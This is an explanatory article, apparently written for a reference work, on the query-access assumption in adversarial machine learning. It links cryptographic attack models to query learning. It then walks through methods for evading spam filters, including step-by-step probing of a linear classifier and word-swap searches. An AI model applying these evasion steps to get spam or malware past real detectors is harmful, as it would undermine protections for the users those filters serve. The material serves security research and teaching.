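# Chosen-plaintext assumptions in adversarial machine learning: when to assume that an attacker can query a classifier

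## Classifiers, attackers and the attack models of cryptography

In machine learning security, a chosen-plaintext assumption is the assumption that an attacker can submit inputs of its choice to a classifier and see the resulting labels. The name comes from cryptography, where a chosen-plaintext attacker obtains encryptions of messages it picked and studies them for clues to the key or to other messages. Researchers who study attacks on spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers adopted the idea, and many of their results depend on it. The assumption fits a system that returns a label to anyone who asks, but some systems return almost nothing that an attacker can use.

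### Classifiers and the attacks on them

A binary classifier is a function f from a set of possible inputs (emails, programs, payment requests) to two labels, "malicious" and "harmless". Many classifiers first compute a number, called the score, and compare it with a threshold to choose the label. The label without the score is called the hard label. A false positive is a harmless input labelled "malicious", such as a job offer in the spam folder. A false negative is a malicious input labelled "harmless", which is what an attacker wants.

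In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks during training from attacks on a deployed model. In a poisoning attack, an attacker who controls part of the training data plants examples that make the model learn the wrong function. Once training ends, the attacker can no longer change the function. Queries belong to this later stage, since only a trained classifier can return labels.

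Two aims matter at that stage, evasion and extraction. Evasion means changing an input x with f(x) = malicious into an x′ with f(x′) = harmless that still does its job, such as an email that still advertises the pills or a program that still steals the passwords. Extraction means using the model's answers to recover its parameters or closely copy its behaviour. Extraction can help with evasion, because an attacker with a good copy can search for an x′ on its own computer, where the defender can't observe the search.

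NIST lists "query access" among the capabilities an attacker may have, defined as submitting queries and receiving labels or confidence scores. This definition is broad. A customer of a cloud service who gets a score to six decimal places has query access, and so, in a way, does a spammer who finds out a day later that one of his accounts is gone. An interaction model is more exact because it specifies which inputs the attacker may choose, what it sees in return, how often it may query, and what it spends or loses on each query.

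### The attack models in order of access

Cryptographers have long classified attackers by their access. A simple cipher illustrates the differences. Suppose a sender replaces each letter of a message (the plaintext) with another letter according to a secret table (the key) and transmits the result (the ciphertext).

A ciphertext-only attacker works from intercepted ciphertext and some general knowledge, such as the language of the message. It counts letters and guesses that the most common one stands for "e". Rivest, in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, recalls Claude Shannon's measure of how much text such an attacker needs, the unicity distance H(K)/D. H(K) is the average number of bits needed to describe a key, and D is the redundancy of the language per letter. Past that length, only one key is likely to turn the ciphertext into sensible text.

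A known-plaintext attacker also has some plaintexts with their matching ciphertexts, but did not choose them. Each pair fills in the table only for the letters it contains, so if none of the plaintexts contains a "q", the attacker still lacks the entry for "q".

A chosen-plaintext attack removes the gaps, because the attacker can ask for the encryption of the whole alphabet and read the full table from one answer. In the batch form, the attacker must choose all its messages before it sees any ciphertext, while in the adaptive form it chooses each message after studying the earlier answers. Adaptivity adds nothing against the letter table, but it can help a great deal elsewhere. For example, finding a hidden threshold among 1,024 possible values takes ten yes-or-no questions if the attacker can base each one on the previous answers, and 1,023 if it must choose them all in advance.

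A chosen-ciphertext attacker can also have ciphertexts of its choice decrypted. This assumption seemed unrealistic until 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher, then at Bell Laboratories, showed a practical version of the attack against web servers that used RSA encryption. The servers revealed only whether a submitted ciphertext decrypted to something in the correct format, which gave the attacker one bit per query, but about a million queries were enough to recover an encrypted message. Answers as limited as a hard label can therefore reveal an entire secret if the attacker can make enough queries.

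Each of these attackers can do whatever the weaker ones can, so a cipher that withstands chosen-plaintext attacks also withstands known-plaintext attacks. But a cipher that withstands one attacker may still fail against a stronger one. ElGamal, for example, resists chosen-plaintext attacks but not chosen-ciphertext attacks, because an attacker can alter a ciphertext in a way that has a predictable effect on its decryption.

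### The indistinguishability game

A security definition specifies what access the attacker has and what counts as success. Cryptographers are generous to the attacker on both. The attacker succeeds if it can tell two encryptions apart, even if it cannot find the key or read a message. Cryptographers state the security requirement as a game between an attacker and a challenger.

1. The challenger generates a secret key, whose length depends on a security parameter k.
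2. The attacker sends messages of its choice to an encryption oracle, a black box that holds the key, and receives the ciphertexts. It may adapt each message to the earlier answers.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The challenger flips a fair coin to pick b = 0 or b = 1, and returns the encryption of m_b.
5. The attacker may go on querying the oracle, even with m₀ and m₁ themselves.
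6. The attacker outputs a guess b′, and wins if b′ = b.

An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance between its probability of winning and ½, or |Pr[b′ = b] − ½|. The cipher is secure under chosen-plaintext attack if every polynomial-time attacker has a negligible advantage, meaning one that drops below 1/p(k) for every polynomial p once k is large enough.

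An attacker can always win this game against a cipher that encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext every time, however well the key is hidden. In step 5 it asks for the encryption of m₀ and compares the result with the ciphertext it received in step 4. Encryption that passes the test must therefore use fresh randomness, or at least something that changes from one message to the next. Passing guarantees that the ciphertext gives an attacker with limited computing power no partial information about the message. Rivest contrasts this standard with practice, where a codebreaker typically wants the key itself and has no use for an approximate one.

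Commonly used classifiers have no comparable guarantee. NIST observes that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that defences for them tend to be based on experiments.

### Why cryptographers grant so much

With public-key encryption, an attacker doesn't need to be given an oracle for step 2 of the game, because the encryption key is public and anyone can use it to encrypt any message.

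The argument for assuming that an attacker can choose the inputs to a system with a secret key is that the system's users rarely control what passes through it. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, give the example of a notary, who must sign more or less any document a client brings in. They also complain that earlier designers had called their schemes "secure" without naming the attack they meant, so it was unsurprising when an unforeseen attack broke those schemes.

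Wartime codebreakers have also induced their opponents to encrypt known text. The British asked the Royal Air Force to lay mines at particular grid positions, hoping that the Germans would send Enigma-encrypted warnings about those positions. The most famous American case dates from May 1942. According to *Water Shortage* (2021), a short history from the US National Security Agency, Navy analysts had solved enough of the Japanese naval code JN-25 to know that a large attack was coming, but the decrypted messages gave its target only as "AF". Analysts at Pearl Harbor thought this was Midway Island, while others suggested Samoa, Hawaii or the US West Coast. Jasper Holmes, one of the analysts, proposed that Midway report by unencrypted radio that it was short of water. The instruction was sent to the island by undersea cable so that the Japanese would not hear it. The Japanese intercepted the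 false report and relayed it to Tokyo, and on 22 May the Navy's station in Melbourne circulated a translation in which AF had enough water for two weeks.

The Melbourne report documents the result of the ruse, but the evidence for its planning comes from the memories of people who were there. In *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, Parker admits that he had written in his official history of 1993 that "no direct evidence exists" for the ruse. He had searched the Pacific Fleet's message files and war diary and found neither the order to Midway nor any trace of the decision. Then Donald Showers, a retired admiral who in 1942 had been an ensign at the desk beside Holmes's, wrote to say that he had watched Holmes propose the plan. Parker also dates the first identification of AF as Midway to 13 March, two months before the ruse. The ruse confirmed what the analysts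 already believed and ended the argument with Washington.

This was only loosely a chosen-plaintext attack. The Americans chose the subject of the message but not its wording, and the single answer revealed what one designator stood for, not a key. Still, it shows that an attacker without access to the cipher machine may be able to get text of its choosing encrypted.

### Kerckhoffs's principle is about something else

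An older rule also assumes a powerful enemy and is easy to confuse with the assumption of query access. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, as Petitcolas (2023) summarizes it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Shannon stated the rule as "the enemy knows the system", and its modern form is that security must depend only on the key.

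Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what an attacker knows about a system's design, while query access concerns what the attacker can do with the running system. An attacker can know the design without having query access, or have query access without knowing the design. For example, an army that captures a cipher machine but not the day's key knows the design but cannot get messages encrypted under that key. A customer of an online classifier can submit inputs without knowing what kind of model it uses. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore does not justify assuming query access, which needs separate reasons.

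Machine learning terminology blurs this line a little. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, black-box if it has minimal knowledge or none, and gray-box in between. A white-box attacker who has the parameters knows more than Kerckhoffs conceded, since he let the defender keep the key secret. That attacker can compute every label privately and doesn't need queries. NIST says only that a black-box attacker "might" have query access, so the term doesn't specify whether the attacker can query the model.

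### Rabin's signatures: the same scheme under two attackers

Digital signatures provide the classic demonstration that a scheme's security depends on the attacker's access. A signer uses a secret key to compute a value from a message, and anyone can check that value with the matching public key. Rivest compares ways of attacking a cipher with ways of learning an unknown function, including membership queries, in which the learner asks for the function's value on a chosen input. He uses a signature scheme by Michael Rabin to illustrate the effect of access on security.

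In simplified form, the signer picks two large primes p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product n. The signature on a message m, treated as a number below n, is a square root of m modulo n, meaning a number s such that s² and m leave the same remainder when divided by n. If m has no root, the signer changes a few bits until it has one. Checking the signature takes one multiplication. Finding s is easy with p and q, but Rabin (1979) proved in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* that without them it is as hard as factoring n.

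The proof turns any forger into a factoring method. The method picks a random k, computes m = k² mod n, and gives m to the forger. Except in rare cases, m has four square roots, in two pairs of the form ±r. The forger cannot tell from m which root k was, so with probability one half it returns a root s from the other pair. Then n divides (s − k)(s + k) but neither factor, and the greatest common divisor of s − k and n is p or q. Rabin extended the argument to a forger that succeeds only once in a thousand tries, which multiplies the main part of the computation by about a thousand.

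A passive attacker gains little from seeing messages with their square roots, because it can make such pairs itself by choosing s at random and squaring it. Anyone can therefore produce a valid signature on some meaningless number. The proof covers only the forging of a signature on a message fixed beforehand, which Goldwasser and colleagues call selective forgery. They state its equivalence with factoring for message spaces that are not sparse.

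Suppose the attacker can choose what the signer signs. It can then run Rabin's proof with the signer in place of the forger. For example, let n = 77, whose secret factors are p = 7 and q = 11. The attacker picks x = 10 and requests a signature on 10² mod 77, which is 23. The square roots of 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the signer returns 32, the attacker computes gcd(10 + 32, 77) = 7, and if it returns 45, the same calculation gives 11. Either factor reveals the other. If the signer returns 10 or 67, the attacker learns nothing and tries another x. Each request works with probability one half, so the chance that ten in a row fail is about one in a thousand, and the size of n hardly matters. This is a total break, because an attacker who knows p and q can sign anything.

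Cryptographers had believed that no signature scheme could resist chosen-message attacks and also have a proof that forging is as hard as factoring. Such a proof seems to let an attacker find the factors by getting the signer to sign chosen messages. Goldwasser and two colleagues call this a paradox, and they constructed a scheme that has both properties.

But the textbook version is unfair to Rabin. Bernstein (2003), in *Proving Tight Security for Standard Rabin-Williams Signatures*, objects that many authors attach Rabin's name to an oversimplified scheme and then break it, and he cites Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest as an example. Rabin's 1979 report supports this objection. In the scheme it describes, the signer appends a random suffix to the message, applies a public hash function that scrambles and shortens the result, and only then extracts a root. Rabin warns of an adversary who feeds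 messages to the signer, and argues that with a 60-bit suffix the adversary has no effective control over the equation the signer solves. Bernstein reported that this scheme was still unbroken in 2003.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that with this repair, in which the signer pads the message at random, a forger no longer extracts roots of arbitrary numbers, so the proof that forgery is equivalent to factoring stops working. Bernstein later gave a proof for a close relative, the Rabin-Williams scheme. It converts any attack that works for every possible hash function into a factoring algorithm of comparable speed, with a success probability of 15/32 at the setting he recommends. In both repaired schemes, the attacker can still request a signature on any message but no longer controls the number to which the secret operation is applied.

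## How chosen plaintexts became queries to a classifier

Rabin's signature scheme is one example in Rivest's 1991 comparison of cryptography and machine learning. He called machine learning and cryptanalysis "sister fields". A codebreaker usually knows the general system and tries to find out which of a known family of decryption functions the users have picked. A learning algorithm tries to work out an unknown function from its outputs on some inputs. These are the same problem in different terms, and Rivest matched the terms of one field to those of the other.

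### Keys, targets and ways of asking

The secret key corresponds to the target function in learning theory, which is the function the learner is trying to identify. The set of all possible keys corresponds to the class of possible target functions. For example, suppose a spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email and compares the sum with a threshold. The filter's particular weights and threshold define the target function, and the class contains the functions defined by every possible choice of weights and threshold.

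| Cryptography | Learning theory | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | Target function | An encryption function needs an efficient inverse; a target function may have none |
| Key space | Class of possible target functions | A codebreaker usually knows the length of the key; a learner may not know how complex the target is |
| Known-plaintext attack | Learning from random examples | A codebreaker often knows the language of the messages; theorists usually assume that the learner does not know how examples are distributed |
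| Chosen-plaintext or chosen-ciphertext attack | Learning with queries | Theorists also study queries about whole guesses, not only about single inputs |
| Work factor | Computational complexity | Cryptographers want to prove that no fast method exists; learning theorists want to find one |
| Unicity distance | Number of examples needed | A learner may face infinitely many possible targets, but needs only an approximate answer |

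The rows on attack types matter most for the security of classifiers. In the known-example model, the attacker has labelled examples that it did not pick, while in the chosen-query model it can ask for the label of any input. Rivest observed that the learner's goal tends to change with its access. Researchers who give a learner only random examples normally ask for a good approximation of the function, while those who let it experiment with the function expect it to identify the function exactly.

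### Membership and equivalence queries

Rivest took his account of queries from Dana Angluin, a computer scientist at Yale. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a learner that tries to identify an unknown set, such as the set of all emails that a filter labels malicious. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one chosen input belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a guess at the whole set. If the guess is wrong, the learner receives a counterexample, which is an input that the guess wrongly includes or leaves out. Angluin requires a learning method to succeed whichever counterexample it receives, even an unhelpful one.

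One of her algorithms translates easily into spam filtering. Suppose a filter has several secret word lists, such as "cheap, pills" and "replica, watch", and flags any email that contains all the words of at least one list. The learner starts by guessing that the filter flags nothing, and an equivalence query returns a flagged email as a counterexample, say "cheap pills shipped today". The learner then removes one word at a time, makes a membership query on what is left, and puts the word back only if the filter no longer flags the email. This leaves "cheap pills", which is one complete list. The learner adds it to its guess and makes another equivalence query. With m lists and a vocabulary of n words, the algorithm makes at most mn membership queries and m + 1 equivalence queries.

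Learning these rules in few queries depends heavily on the counterexamples. Angluin proved that if equivalence queries return only yes or no, some rules of this kind with 2n words and n + 1 lists take at least 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. With 80 words and 41 lists, that is about a trillion queries. This seems to favor the defender, since no spam filter will inspect an attacker's guess at its rule and return a message that the guess misclassifies.

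An attacker can often replace equivalence queries with labelled examples. It tests its guess on a random sample and treats any disagreement as the counterexample that an equivalence query would have returned. Let ε be the error rate the attacker will tolerate and δ the risk of failure it will accept. Angluin's argument works if the i-th test uses at least (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) examples. A guess with an error rate above ε then passes that test with probability at most δ/2ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to at most δ over all the tests. For an error rate of 1% and a 5% risk of failure, the first test needs 369 examples. The attacker gets an approximate copy instead of an exact one, and the copy is good only for inputs like those in the sample.

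Angluin's best-known result, published in 1987, is an algorithm that identifies any finite automaton exactly, using membership and equivalence queries. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state in which it stops. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Membership queries let the learner tell states apart, because two strings must lead to different states if adding the same ending to both makes the automaton accept one and reject the other. Each counterexample lets the learner find at least one state missing from its guess.

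Without queries the problem looks intractable. Angluin had shown in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of labelled strings is NP-complete, so an efficient method would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Rivest summarizes this as showing that learning such sets from random examples is NP-complete, which is a little too strong, because a learner might predict the labels well without finding a small automaton. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later proved that predicting the labels from random examples, however the learner represents its hypothesis, is as hard as problems on which cryptographers rely, such as inverting RSA. If those problems are hard, the ability to choose queries makes an infeasible task feasible. This is a strong theoretical reason not to treat an attacker who can query as only slightly better informed than one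 who can only watch.

### Chosen plaintext or chosen ciphertext?

In Rivest's comparison, the unknown function is the decryption function. Its inputs are ciphertexts, so a learner that chooses an input is carrying out a chosen-ciphertext attack.

He illustrates this with a cipher whose secret is a function f that outputs one bit. To encrypt a message bit, the sender applies f to the last n bits of ciphertext and flips the message bit if the result is 1. An attacker with matching plaintext and ciphertext can work out the value of f only on the n-bit strings that happened to appear in the traffic. An attacker who can have chosen ciphertexts decrypted can put any n bits in front and learn the value of f on them, which is exactly a membership query.

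If the unknown function is the encryption function, a query is a chosen plaintext. A query to a classifier could be likened to either a chosen plaintext or a chosen ciphertext, because a classifier has no inverse and nobody decrypts its labels. "Chosen plaintext" is the natural name, since an email entering a filter resembles a plaintext entering a cipher machine. The answers, though, are more like those in a chosen-ciphertext attack. Encryption returns a whole ciphertext, while a filter that gives a hard label returns one bit, as the web servers in Bleichenbacher's attack did. "Chosen plaintext" is therefore best read as meaning that the attacker picks the inputs, without specifying how much information the classifier returns.

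### Functions that queries do not reveal

In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1991), Angluin and Kharitonov used cryptography to find classes of functions for which membership queries don't help a learner. Their learner may ask for the label of any string and may also draw random labelled examples. It must then predict the label of one new example without making any more queries. The proof shows how a successful learner could be used to break the underlying cryptography.

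1. Take a public-key encryption system for one-bit messages that resists chosen-ciphertext attack. Its decryption function assigns 0 or 1 to each ciphertext, so it is a kind of classifier.
2. Suppose some efficient learner can predict functions of this kind and is right at least three times in four.
3. An attacker on the encryption system runs this learner. Whenever the learner makes a membership query, the attacker has that string decrypted and passes on the result. Whenever the learner wants a random example, the attacker encrypts a random bit with the public key.
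4. When the learner is ready to predict, the attacker gives it the ciphertext that it has to break. The learner's prediction is the decrypted bit, with probability at least ¾.

This contradicts the security of the encryption system, so no such learner exists. The same holds for any class of functions rich enough to express decryption. Angluin and Kharitonov show that quite simple classes qualify if inverting RSA, factoring certain integers or recognizing squares modulo a composite number is hard. These classes include logical formulas that use each variable at most three times, and threshold circuits of a constant depth, which amount to shallow neural networks whose units each compare a weighted sum with a threshold. They also include intersections of finite automata, even though queries make a single automaton easy to learn.

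A second theorem uses digital signatures. Suppose each example carries a signature and the classifier labels everything without a valid signature 0. A learner that can't forge signatures gets an informative answer only about examples it has already seen, so queries don't help it. It follows, again under a cryptographic assumption, that queries make little difference for two common types of logical rule, ORs of ANDs and ANDs of ORs. Either an efficient learner can predict these rules without queries, at least when the rules and the source of examples are not too complex, or it can't predict them even with queries.

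Near the end of their paper, they remark that the algorithm for finite automata must be free to ask about any string. If the learner may ask only about strings from a restricted set, automata can become unlearnable under the same assumptions. An attacker who must submit programs that run or emails that a server will deliver faces this kind of restriction, so results that assume free choice of inputs may overstate what the attacker can learn.

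### Query attacks reach spam filters

People who attacked spam filters thought of querying them without needing this theory. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, credits John Graham-Cumming with an early suggestion of the idea at a 2004 spam conference at MIT. His attack trained a second filter on the target filter's responses to find words that make a spam message look harmless.

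In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek framed the spammer's problem as a question in learning theory, asking how many queries an attacker needs to find the input it most prefers among those a classifier labels harmless. They called this adversarial classifier reverse engineering, a name that comes from neither cryptography nor Angluin's work.

Barreno's Berkeley dissertation, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), placed such attacks in a general taxonomy. Like NIST later, Barreno separated attacks on training from attacks on a finished classifier. He noted that an attacker can often use a finished classifier as an "oracle" that labels queries, and he called this a probing attack. He also pointed out that an attacker who knows enough about the training data and the algorithm may not have to probe.

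Barreno cites Rivest's comparison in posing an open problem. In a good cryptosystem, hiding the key is enough to protect the message. Barreno asks whether hiding something about a learning system, such as its training data or its choice of features, could make the attacker's task just as hopeless. He describes this question as "similar but not exactly the same" as Rivest's. In his version, breaking a cipher corresponds to working out enough about a classifier to find its false negatives. The Berkeley group presented the taxonomy again in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010) and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011, first author Ling Huang).

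Nelson, who worked with Barreno, was more explicit about what he took from cryptographers. His guidelines include Kerckhoffs's principle and "conservative design", the rule that an analyst shouldn't place unreasonable limits on the attacker. But he warned that an analysis of an all-powerful attacker shows little about realistic ones and can lead to an "unnecessarily bleak outlook" on machine learning.

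Barreno and Nelson adopted the idea of the chosen-plaintext attack more than its name. Both call it "probing" when they discuss attacks, but Nelson uses Angluin's term, "membership queries", when he proves theorems about them. The vocabulary matters because they didn't adopt cryptography's security definitions along with the idea. A paper that grants an attacker membership queries specifies the attacker's access, but it must still define success, and cryptography's definition doesn't suit a spam filter.

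### An evader does not need the key

The classifier's counterpart to a codebreaker's key would be its complete function, but a spammer needs only one email that gets through and still sells the product. Nelson and his colleagues showed that, for a broad family of classifiers, finding a nearly optimal email of this kind is easier than reconstructing the boundary between the two labels. In this respect, evasion is more like forging a signature than recovering a key, since a forger also needs only one item that passes the check.

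The resemblance is limited because valid signatures are extremely rare among all possible strings, while anyone can write a harmless email, such as "See you at lunch", that gets past a spam filter. Evasion is worth studying only if the new input has to stay close to what the attacker wanted to send, which is why Lowd and Meek included the attacker's costs.

Someone attacking a classifier can also use an approximate answer, which a codebreaker rarely can because, as Rivest notes, the functions normally used in cryptography have no good approximations. (The cipher with the secret function f is an exception, since a copy of f that is right 99% of the time decrypts 99% of the plaintext.) A copy of a spam filter that agrees with the original on 99% of emails is useful to a spammer, but that figure can overstate how useful. If the copy is accurate on ordinary mail, its errors may lie in the narrow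 region between spam and legitimate mail, where the spammer will be searching.

The most important difference is that a classifier has to generalise. It must label emails that nobody has seen before, and it can do this only if it treats similar emails in similar ways. If it flags an advertisement for pills, it should also flag the same advertisement with a different greeting. One answer therefore gives an attacker evidence about many inputs that the attacker never submitted. Cryptographers design ciphers so that the encryption of one message gives no usable information about the encryption of a slightly different one.

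Classifiers also differ from ciphers in how they change over time. In the indistinguishability game, the key stays the same throughout. Users of a real cipher do change their keys, but as Rivest observes, they do so suddenly rather than gradually, and if the new key is independent of the old one, everything the attacker had learned about the old key becomes useless. A spam filter changes in smaller steps. Barreno's experiments on the SpamBayes filter, for instance, assume an organisation that retrains the filter periodically, perhaps every week, on the mail it has received. Last week's answers are then out of date but still informative. The attacker's own queries may also end up in the training data and so change the filter, whereas a query to a cipher never alters the key.

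### Hard to learn, easy to evade

Some functions resist every efficient learner, even one with membership queries, so a defender might try to build a classifier out of one. Pseudorandom functions are the extreme case. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to construct them, assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. A short secret key selects one function from a family. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish it from a random function, even if it chooses its queries adaptively. Valiant used this result to argue that a learner can't even approximate general logical circuits, with or without queries.

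Suppose a filter labels an email malicious if the first bit of a pseudorandom function's output on that email is 1, and harmless otherwise. After submitting a million emails, an attacker still has at most a negligibly better than even chance of predicting the label of a new one. By the standards of learning theory, this filter is as secure as it could be.

It is also useless. It flags about half of all legitimate mail and lets through about half of all spam, and training cannot improve it, because its label for one advertisement has no relation to its label for the next. A spammer can evade it without any skill or knowledge of the function. If he writes ten versions of his advertisement with small changes in wording, the chance that the filter flags all ten is about one in a thousand.

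The defender could make the filter stricter, so that it passes only one email in a billion. Spammers would then need about a billion attempts to get an email through, but so would honest senders, unless they held the secret key and used it to add a tag that the filter accepts. Cryptographers call this design message authentication. It is sound, but it checks who sent a message rather than whether the message is spam.

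A less extreme example shows why the theorems of Angluin and Kharitonov offer a defender so little. Suppose we take any classifier from one of their hard classes and add the rule that every email beginning with the word "Invoice" is harmless. The class is still hard to learn, because predicting the labels of other emails is as difficult as before, yet a spammer can get every email through by beginning it with "Invoice". The theorems rule out an efficient method that predicts well for every function in the class and every distribution of examples, but an evader faces one function and can choose an input whose label is easy to predict.

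A classifier can also be very easy to approximate and very hard to evade. Suppose it labels one secret string of n bits harmless and every other string malicious. A copy that labels every string malicious is wrong about only one string in 2ⁿ. But Angluin used sets of this kind to prove that a learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to identify the target, and an attacker looking for the string labeled harmless faces the same search. Such a classifier works as a password check but not as a spam filter, which has to accept many different emails.

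## Measuring evasion by the number of queries

Learning a classifier can take far more queries than evading it. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defined a separate measure of how hard a classifier is to evade, and later theoretical work builds on its definitions.

### The attacker's cost

Suppose the classifier describes each input as a vector x of n features, such as the number of times each word appears in an email. Let t be the input the attacker would send if there were no classifier. For a spammer, t is the email with the best sales pitch. Changing t makes it less effective, and a cost function A(x) measures the loss. Lowd and Meek mostly study costs that add up over the features:

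A(x) = c₁|x₁ − t₁| + c₂|x₂ − t₂| + … + cₙ|xₙ − tₙ|

Each cᵢ is a positive number, the amount that changing feature i by one unit adds to the cost. Removing the product's name from an advertisement would add a lot, and removing most other words would add less. If every cᵢ is 1 and the features record only whether a word is present, the cost is the number of words that the spammer adds or removes.

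The minimal adversarial cost of a classifier f is the lowest cost of any input that f labels harmless:

MAC(f, A) = min { A(x) : f(x) = harmless }

Finding a lowest-cost input may be too hard, so Lowd and Meek also accept any input classified as harmless with A(x) ≤ k · MAC(f, A), for some constant k. They call a set of classifiers ACRE k-learnable, after "adversarial classifier reverse engineering", if a single algorithm can find such an input for every classifier in the set and every cost function under consideration. The number of membership queries it makes must be polynomial in the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the classifier and of the attacker's starting examples.

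This definition limits queries but not computing time. For one type of rule, Lowd and Meek's attacker learns the rule with queries and then searches all the harmless inputs by brute force, which could take longer than any attacker can wait.

The minimal adversarial cost can also measure security, because it is the lowest cost at which an evasion can succeed. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) uses it this way to evaluate a classifier that detects Twitter bots. Finding the exact value can take a lot of computation. The cost of any successful evasion is an upper bound, but a defender who wants assurance needs a lower bound, which guarantees that no evasion has a cost below that bound.

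### What the attacker starts with

Lowd and Meek's attacker knows the features and its own cost function, has one malicious input and one harmless input, and can get the hard label of any feature vector. The two inputs are easy to obtain, since a spammer has his own blocked advertisement and any ordinary email. The ability to query any vector is a much stronger assumption. Lowd and Meek call it an idealization, because an attacker may not know how to construct an email that produces a given vector. Queries also add nothing to the attacker's cost, because A(x) applies only to the email it finally sends and not to the test messages that the filter flagged along the way.

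The harmless example gives the attacker a point on the other side of the boundary and an upper limit on the minimal cost. If every input had the same cost, the example would already be optimal and the attack would need no queries.

### Evading a linear classifier

A linear classifier, like many spam filters of the time, compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Lowd and Meek's algorithm for features that can take any numerical value is easiest to follow with two features. Suppose a classifier labels an input (a, b) malicious if 2a + b exceeds 4. The attacker wants to send (3, 2) and prefers to change it as little as possible, measured by adding the sizes of the changes in a and b. The attacker knows that (0, 0) is harmless and that the classifier is linear, but doesn't know the weights 2 and 1 or the threshold 4.

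1. **Find a sign witness.** This is a pair of inputs that differ in one feature and have different labels. The attacker starts from (3, 2) and changes one feature at a time to match (0, 0). Changing a gives (0, 2), which the classifier labels harmless. The pair shows that a has a positive weight, because the input with the larger a is the malicious one.
2. **Search for the boundary.** Keeping b at 2, the attacker tries a = 1.5 (malicious), a = 0.75 (harmless), a = 1.125 (malicious), and so on. Each query halves the interval, which closes in on a = 1.
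3. **Measure the other weights.** The attacker moves one unit of a away from the boundary, to (0, 2), and then increases b until the label flips, at b = 4. It took two units of b to make up for one unit of a, so b has half the weight of a.
4. **Change the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost.** Both features cost the same, so the attacker changes a. A last search along a from (3, 2) ends at (1, 2), at a cost of 2.

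Changing one feature is enough because both the score and the cost are sums. The score of (3, 2) is 8, so it has to fall by 4. Changing a lowers the score by 2 per unit of cost, changing b lowers it by only 1, and changing both lowers it by less than 2 on average. The minimal adversarial cost is therefore 4/2 = 2.

The best feature to change depends on the cost function. If changing a by one unit costs 3, the attacker's best option is to lower b from 2 to −2, at a cost of 4. But if b counts how often a word appears, it can't go below zero, and the lowest-cost evasion is (2, 0), which changes both features and costs 5. The rule that changing one feature is enough therefore relies on the features having no limits.

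The attacker can measure the weights to any precision, though not exactly. Lowd and Meek prove that for any ε > 0 the algorithm finds an evasion within a factor 1 + ε of the minimal cost. Finding the sign witness takes at most n queries, and the number of queries for each weight grows only logarithmically in 1/ε and in the ratio between the weights. A very small weight could make a search long, so the attacker uses its own costs to calculate the weight below which a feature would be a worse choice than the one in the sign witness, and treats any smaller weight as zero.

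The search needs this many steps because the classifier returns only a hard label. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that an attacker who saw the score could find all the weights of a linear classifier with D features from D + 1 queries. Suppose the score in the example is 2a + b − 4. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have scores of −4, −2 and −3, which are enough to work out the formula.

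### Words that are present or absent

Many spam filters record only whether an email contains each word, so each feature is 0 or 1, and an attacker can't find the boundary by changing one gradually.

For these classifiers, Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a feature has a sign witness is NP-complete. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether any of the whole numbers in a given set add up to a target. Suppose a filter gives three words the weights 3, 5 and 9, gives a fourth word the weight ½, and flags any email whose total exceeds 12. The fourth word affects the label only if the other words in the email add up to exactly 12, as 3 and 9 do. If the threshold were 11, the fourth word would never affect the label, because no combination of 3, 5 and 9 makes 11. Three words are easy to check by hand, but no known method is fast for every list of hundreds of words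 with large weights, even if the attacker knows all the weights.

Evasion is much easier. Lowd and Meek's algorithm for this case assumes that all changes to the desired email count equally. It starts from the harmless email and tries to reduce the number of changes. It undoes any single change, or replaces any two changes with one other change, if the result still gets through. It stops when neither move works.

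For example, suppose a spammer's email scores 10 and the filter flags anything above 4, so the score must fall by at least 6. Deleting "pills" would lower it by 4 and deleting "cheap" by 3. Adding "meeting" or "regards" would lower it by 2 each, and adding "schedule" or "attached" by 1 each. The spammer doesn't know any of these numbers, but his search has found that the email gets through with all four words added. If he undid any one of these changes, the filter would flag the email. But he can replace "schedule" and "attached" with the deletion of "cheap", and then replace "meeting" and "regards" with the deletion of "pills". That leaves two changes, the minimum, since no single change lowers the score by 6.

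The algorithm doesn't always find the minimum, but it never ends with more than twice as many changes. Suppose the cheapest evasion makes m changes and the score has to fall by u. The best of those m changes must lower the score by at least u/m. Now suppose the search has stopped at a version with more than 2m changes. Undoing any one of them would get the email flagged, so the remaining changes together lower the score by less than u. There are at least 2m of them, enough for m pairs, so at least one pair lowers the score by less than u/m. The attacker could replace that pair with the best change from the cheapest evasion, which means that the search should not have stopped. (The full proof also deals with changes that appear in both versions.)

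### The test on spam filters

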